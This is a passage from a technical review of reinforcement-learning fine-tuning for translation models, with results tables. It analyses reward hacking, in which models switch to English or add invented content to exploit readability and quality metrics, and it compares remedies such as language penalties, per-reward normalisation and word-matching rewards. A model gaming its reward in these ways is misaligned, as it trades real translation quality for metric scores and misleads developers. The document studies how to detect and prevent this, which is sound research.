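| LLaMAX, many languages | MetricX with penalty | 3.96% | 12.38 spBLEU |
| LLaMAX, many languages | MetricX with penalty and word matching | 4.44% | 18.11 spBLEU |
| NLLB, Ukrainian with English and Czech | Before RAFT | not reported | 59.4 BLEURT |
| NLLB, Ukrainian with English and Czech | RAFT | not reported | 41.4 BLEURT |
| NLLB, Ukrainian with English and Czech | RAFT+ | not reported | 65.9 BLEURT |

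In the Chinese experiment, the lowest win rate after training with GRPO was 33.2%. The penalty alone reached 71.5%, and adding normalisation raised that to 74.0%. This 2.5-point gain could be chance, because the test set has only about 1,000 segments and the researchers report a single result for each method. The penalty worked about as well with Dr. GRPO, which finished with 1.2% non-Chinese output and a win rate of 69.6%.

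RAFT+ also did little harm where it wasn't needed. Its final average BLEURT score was higher than RAFT's in 10 of He and colleagues' 12 settings and within half a point in the other two. The largest gains were in the three NLLB runs that had collapsed under RAFT, which all finished between 65 and 66 with RAFT+. In the run with COMET-QE-DA, average chrF rose from 39.5 to 49.8 with RAFT+ but fell to 20.7 with RAFT. This makes the recovery more convincing, because chrF doesn't have the weaknesses of a trained metric.

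He and colleagues didn't test the language rule and the length rule separately, so some of the improvement may come from the length rule. They also asked professional translators to compare Llama 2's translations before and after RAFT+. The translators rated the later version better or equal in 92.5% of cases for English to Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese to English. These ratings support the training as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of the penalty because the comparison didn't include plain RAFT.

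He and colleagues tried a finite penalty, subtracting 1 point for the same faults in minimum risk training, but the model still did not improve steadily. The method had also failed without the penalty, so the result may be due more to minimum risk training than to the size of the deduction.

### The side effects of a large penalty

Ichihara and colleagues' TRank scores suggest that langdetect penalised many correct answers. After GRPO with the penalty, the average score was −0.66. If Chinese outputs averaged about −2.5 and each rejected output counted as 10, langdetect rejected about 15% of the outputs, close to the 14.6% of human translations that it apparently failed to recognise as Chinese. The reported rate of 1.2% is much lower because its denominator already accounts for such misses.

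These mistakes don't always affect training. If langdetect rejects all eight outputs for a prompt, perhaps because the text is mostly a name or a link, they all get the same penalty, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the average. If it rejects only some of them, training favours wording that langdetect classifies as Chinese, whether or not it is better Chinese.

If a model always answers in English, every output gets the same penalty, so the penalty cancels out and can't push the model back towards Chinese. Developers therefore need to apply it while the model still produces some answers in Chinese.

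A large penalty can also reduce the influence of the other rewards. Suppose langdetect rejects one output in a group of eight, and the TRank scores of the other seven have a standard deviation of about 1. The penalty raises the standard deviation of the total reward to about 4. GRPO divides by that number, so differences in readability and translation quality among the seven Chinese outputs count for about a quarter as much as usual. MO-GRPO scales BLEURT separately, so BLEURT keeps its influence. This may be why using both remedies gave the highest win rate.

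A much smaller penalty would probably have worked. By the earlier estimates, non-Chinese text gained only about 1.0 to 1.3 points on TRank and lost a little on BLEURT, so a deduction of 2 or 3 points should have been enough on average. Nobody has published a comparison of penalty sizes for this problem.

*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) describes another reward with a language check. It gives 1 point if all the text is in the right script, plus 1.5 times a score for similarity of meaning. The paper calls the check a hard constraint, but because the two parts are added, an output in the wrong script could still earn a higher reward than one in the right script if its similarity score were more than 0.67 higher. That would be rare if the scores mostly run from 0 to 1, but a stricter rule would prevent it.

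*LANG* (2026) describes a rule for reasoning models under which an output earns a reward only if its language, format and final answer are all correct. A model therefore can't make up for the wrong language by scoring well on the other criteria. The rule suits mathematics better than translation, because translation quality is a matter of degree.

### Results of per-reward normalisation

MO-GRPO kept Llama mostly in Chinese without any language check, and its win rate was almost the same as that of GRPO with the penalty. Not needing a check would be an advantage for languages that no detector identifies reliably.

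In English-to-Japanese translation, MO-GRPO also had the highest win rate with all three models: 68.8% for Llama, 76.8% for Sarashina and 88.8% for Qwen. Ordinary GRPO's win rates were 35.6%, 66.0% and 53.0%. Ichihara and colleagues report that Llama no longer answered in English, but again they give no count.

Qwen's 88.8% win rate is surprising, because its readability and BLEURT scores stayed within about 0.01 of the untrained model's. The judge must have preferred something that neither score measured, such as fewer stray notes or untranslated words. So the win rates are good evidence that MO-GRPO produced better translations, but weaker evidence that it did so by balancing the two rewards.

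MO-GRPO improved readability only slightly. Llama's Japanese readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.69, and Sarashina's from 0.70 to 0.76. GRPO's gains were much larger, but some of them came from English text, so they are not a fair target. Still, a developer who mainly wants easier Japanese may find MO-GRPO's gains too small. In Chinese, GRPO with the penalty ended with an easier average TRank score than MO-GRPO with the penalty (−0.66 against −0.47), even though slightly more of its output was in the wrong language, so its Chinese was probably a little easier to read.

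A separate experiment on general instructions supports the same conclusion. Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to favour long answers with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. Under GRPO, Qwen's score from the reward model rose from 5.55 to 5.81, while its length score fell from 0.42 to 0.36. Under MO-GRPO, the scores barely changed, to 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers consider staying close to the starting model the right outcome when two important goals conflict. This is certainly safer, but it means the training achieved very little.

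Normalisation also depends on having a reward that favours the target language. BLEURT, which played that role here, requires human reference translations.

Pre-Norm, a simpler variant that uses fixed scales, also avoided reward hacking. Ichihara and colleagues measured the average and spread of each reward on 2021 translation data, then used those values throughout training instead of recalculating them for every group. MO-GRPO did only slightly better than Pre-Norm.

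Fixed values don't account for differences in scores between types of text. Untrained Llama's Japanese translations averaged 0.43 for readability on news and 0.74 on social media posts. If the average and spread were fixed using news, a typical social media translation would start with a readability advantage of about +1.5. Training would then reinforce most translations of social media posts, good or bad, because the posts were easier. Ichihara and colleagues warn that such differences could make learning unstable, which is a good reason to recalculate the average for each prompt even if the spread stays fixed.

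### What a language penalty leaves open

A language penalty does not correct faults in text that is in the right language. With a penalty added to MetricX, LLaMAX scored 12.38 spBLEU when translating from the seven test languages, below the untrained model's 15.73. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower score to over-translation, meaning that the model adds content.

Average length explains only part of the fall. The trained model's translations averaged 79 tokens, compared with 62 for the human ones, but the untrained model's were longer still, at 83. The untrained model may have written a few extremely long translations, while the trained one may have added a little invented content to many. The published averages aren't enough to confirm this.

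Liu and colleagues therefore added the word-matching score described earlier. The full reward, which they call WALAR, is:

```
reward = -25                                 if the language is wrong
reward = MetricX score + 20 × word match     if the language is right
```

The word match is:

```
precision  = matched pairs / words in the translation
recall     = matched pairs / words in the source
word match = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
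```

Two words count as a match if the software links them in both directions, from source to translation and back. Suppose a source and its translation have 20 words each, and 18 pairs match. Precision and recall are both 0.9, so the word match adds 18 points to the reward. If the model adds 10 invented words, precision falls to 0.6 and the points fall to 14.4. If it instead leaves out half of the translation, recall falls to 0.45 and the points fall to 12.

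These differences are large enough to change which translation scores higher. In the gymnastics example, MetricX scored a Chinese translation with invented content 0.86 points higher than a flawed one without it. Deducting 3.6 points for the invented words would reverse that order.

With the full reward, training raised spBLEU from 15.73 to 18.11 for translation out of the seven languages and from 18.81 to 20.87 for translation into them. Average length fell to 65 tokens, close to the human figure. Adding the word match to the reward therefore made training improve translation instead of worsening it.

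Liu and colleagues also varied the weight of the word match. On their validation data, average spBLEU was 12.88 with no word match, 18.32 with a weight of 5, 19.71 with a weight of 20 and 16.66 with a weight of 25. A weight of 5 thus gave about four-fifths of the largest gain. They don't explain the drop at 25, but a larger weight also increases the reward for exploiting the word match, for example by copying source words.

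The model trained with no word match scored best on MetricX, even when the evaluation included human references. A developer who used MetricX to choose the word-match weight would have picked the version with the worst spBLEU. Liu and colleagues relied on spBLEU partly because of this kind of score inflation.

In the human evaluation described earlier, raters preferred the version of LLaMAX trained with WALAR in 42% of cases for Azerbaijani to Portuguese and the original in 24%. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. The raters did not see translations from the model trained without the word match, so the evidence for including it still comes from automatic scores.

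WALAR raised average spBLEU by 2.2 points for LLaMAX, but only by 1.0 for a 4-billion-parameter TranslateGemma model and 0.5 for Qwen3-8B. Liu and colleagues also used the WALAR reward without reinforcement learning, training LLaMAX to imitate the best of 32 translations of each sentence. This raised spBLEU by 1.6 points, so much of the benefit came from the reward rather than from the reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO.

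WALAR did not eliminate wrong-language output either. For translation out of the seven test languages, GlotLID still rejected 7% to 8% of LLaMAX's outputs after training, compared with 10% to 11% before. One reason may be that training left out most languages written without spaces between words, as well as target languages that MetricX doesn't support. Some of the rejections may be GlotLID's mistakes.

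### Objections to both remedies

MO-GRPO gives every reward the same weight, which is wrong when one goal matters more than another. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge this and give safety and style as an example. Easy Japanese is another example, because an accurate evacuation warning is still of some use when it is difficult to read, but an easy one with the wrong meaning could be dangerous.

A developer could address this by normalising the rewards first and then weighting them, as Ichihara and colleagues suggest. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GDPO, a close relative of MO-GRPO, with such weights. Normalising first also makes it easier to choose a weight. In the earlier example of one English and seven Japanese outputs, BLEURT would need 4.9 times the weight of readability to remove the incentive to answer in English under GRPO, but only 1.3 times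 under MO-GRPO. Nobody has published a test of weighted normalisation on a language switch.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes a more basic criticism. It argues that normalisation is still a hidden form of weighting, so conflicting goals can still pull training in different directions. This is true, but readability and the target language conflict only because English text gets such high readability scores. A good translation can be both easy to read and in Japanese. A language check removes the conflict, while normalisation only changes the balance between the two goals.

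Another objection concerns noise when a group's scores are nearly identical. Ichihara and colleagues' code adds 0.0001 to the divisor, but this helps only when the scores are practically the same. With a spread of 0.005, it reduces the advantages by only 2%.

Adding the rewards first does not avoid this problem. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that rewards that move in opposite directions can cancel out when summed, leaving a total with almost no spread, so GRPO magnifies noise in this case too. This could easily happen in a group with both English and Japanese outputs.

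*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) reports that GRPO training collapsed on Tibetan. The paper attributes the collapse to the rewards losing their variance during a long run, and concludes that adding 0.0001 to the divisor was not enough to prevent it. Noise is therefore a reason to watch the spread of each reward during training, but not a strong reason to prefer a plain sum.

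The main objection to a language penalty is that it works only as well as the language detector, which has the weaknesses described earlier. Adding normalisation gives some protection that doesn't depend on the detector, as long as another reward favours the target language.

Each rule covers only the faults its developers already know about. He and colleagues acknowledge that RAFT+ does not catch fluent but invented content. In one of their NLLB settings, average BLEURT fell slightly, from 61.2 to 60.5 with the rules and to 61.0 without them. They suspect that other kinds of error caused the declines.

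WALAR also shows that one repair can create the need for another. The language check did not stop the model from adding content. The word match discouraged this but encouraged the model to copy source words, so Liu and colleagues also needed MaskLID. Li and colleagues conclude from earlier work on reward hacking that developers need several layers of protection that adapt as training goes on. That seems right, but a language penalty is still worth including because it adds little overhead and addresses the largest known fault.

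### Approaches without a direct test

Researchers have proposed or used several other approaches that might help, but no published study appears to have tested any of them against a language switch caused by a readability or quality estimation score.

**A stronger KL penalty.** *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2026) describes a KL penalty as the most common protection against reward hacking. The switch to English happened despite a penalty of ordinary strength. By the earlier idealised calculation, holding back a model with Llama's starting error rate would take a penalty nearly seven times as strong. A penalty that strong would also hold back changes developers want, such as simpler Japanese, because it applies to any departure from the starting model.

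Early stopping, which keeps the best saved version of a model, can rescue a run that improves before it declines. It was not enough for He and colleagues' worst NLLB runs, which still finished far below their starting point.

**Less random sampling.** Sampling more probable words should produce fewer wrong-language outputs for training to reinforce. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 kept Llama's reasoning mostly in Ukrainian, but accuracy improved less, especially on harder problems. On MATH500, it rose by less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 in the run that switched to English. That reward checked only the final answer, so the result may not apply to rewards for readable text. Ichihara and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and Llama still switched languages.

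**Training on several languages at once.** In the same study, training on a mixture of four languages kept Llama's reasoning mostly in Ukrainian. Mixing languages is unlikely to be enough when the reward ignores the output language, because LLaMAX was trained on 1,016 language directions together and still switched languages.

Software could restrict a model's output tokens by blocking Latin letters while it writes Japanese or Chinese, which would make an English answer impossible. This would also block legitimate names, such as the drug name ZMapp, which one of WALAR's Chinese translations correctly keeps in Latin letters. Blocking a script also can't separate Spanish from Portuguese, which use the same one. The nearest evidence is a study of Chinese and English reasoning by Li, Xin and colleagues, in which forcing a model to stay in one language lowered its accuracy on MATH500 by 5.6 points.

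**Better scoring models.** He and colleagues recommend that developers of translation metrics account for wrong-language output. Training a scorer on examples of it could help, but a quality estimation model would also need the target language as an input. Li and colleagues' *RIVAL* keeps updating the reward model on the translation model's latest outputs. This could in principle catch a new fault as it spreads, but they developed it for invented subtitle lines and preferences between translations.

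**Rewards for individual words.** Ramos and colleagues (2025) use xCOMET to mark errors within a translation and penalise them by severity. This gives a model more precise feedback than one score for the whole sentence. It would discourage language switching only if xCOMET marked words in the wrong language as errors. It may not, since it scored a Korean translation at 97.90 on a task that required Chinese.

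**Training for fluency in the target language.** Samuel and colleagues started with an 11-billion-parameter model already trained on a large amount of Norwegian text. They trained it briefly on 1,000 English conversations, then used reinforcement learning on Norwegian prompts, with another language model grading the overall quality of each response. The model sometimes replied in English at first, but it soon replied consistently in Norwegian. Its fluency score rose from 87.5% to around 93% within about 50 steps, then stayed stable.

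Five native speakers compared responses from the model trained with reinforcement learning with those from a version trained on translated examples, and preferred the reinforcement-learning model's responses in 67.5% of comparisons. This is an encouraging example of reinforcement learning moving a model towards the target language. But the reward came from a judge that graded whole responses, with no readability formula to exploit, so the result doesn't show that a fluent model would resist a reward that favours English.
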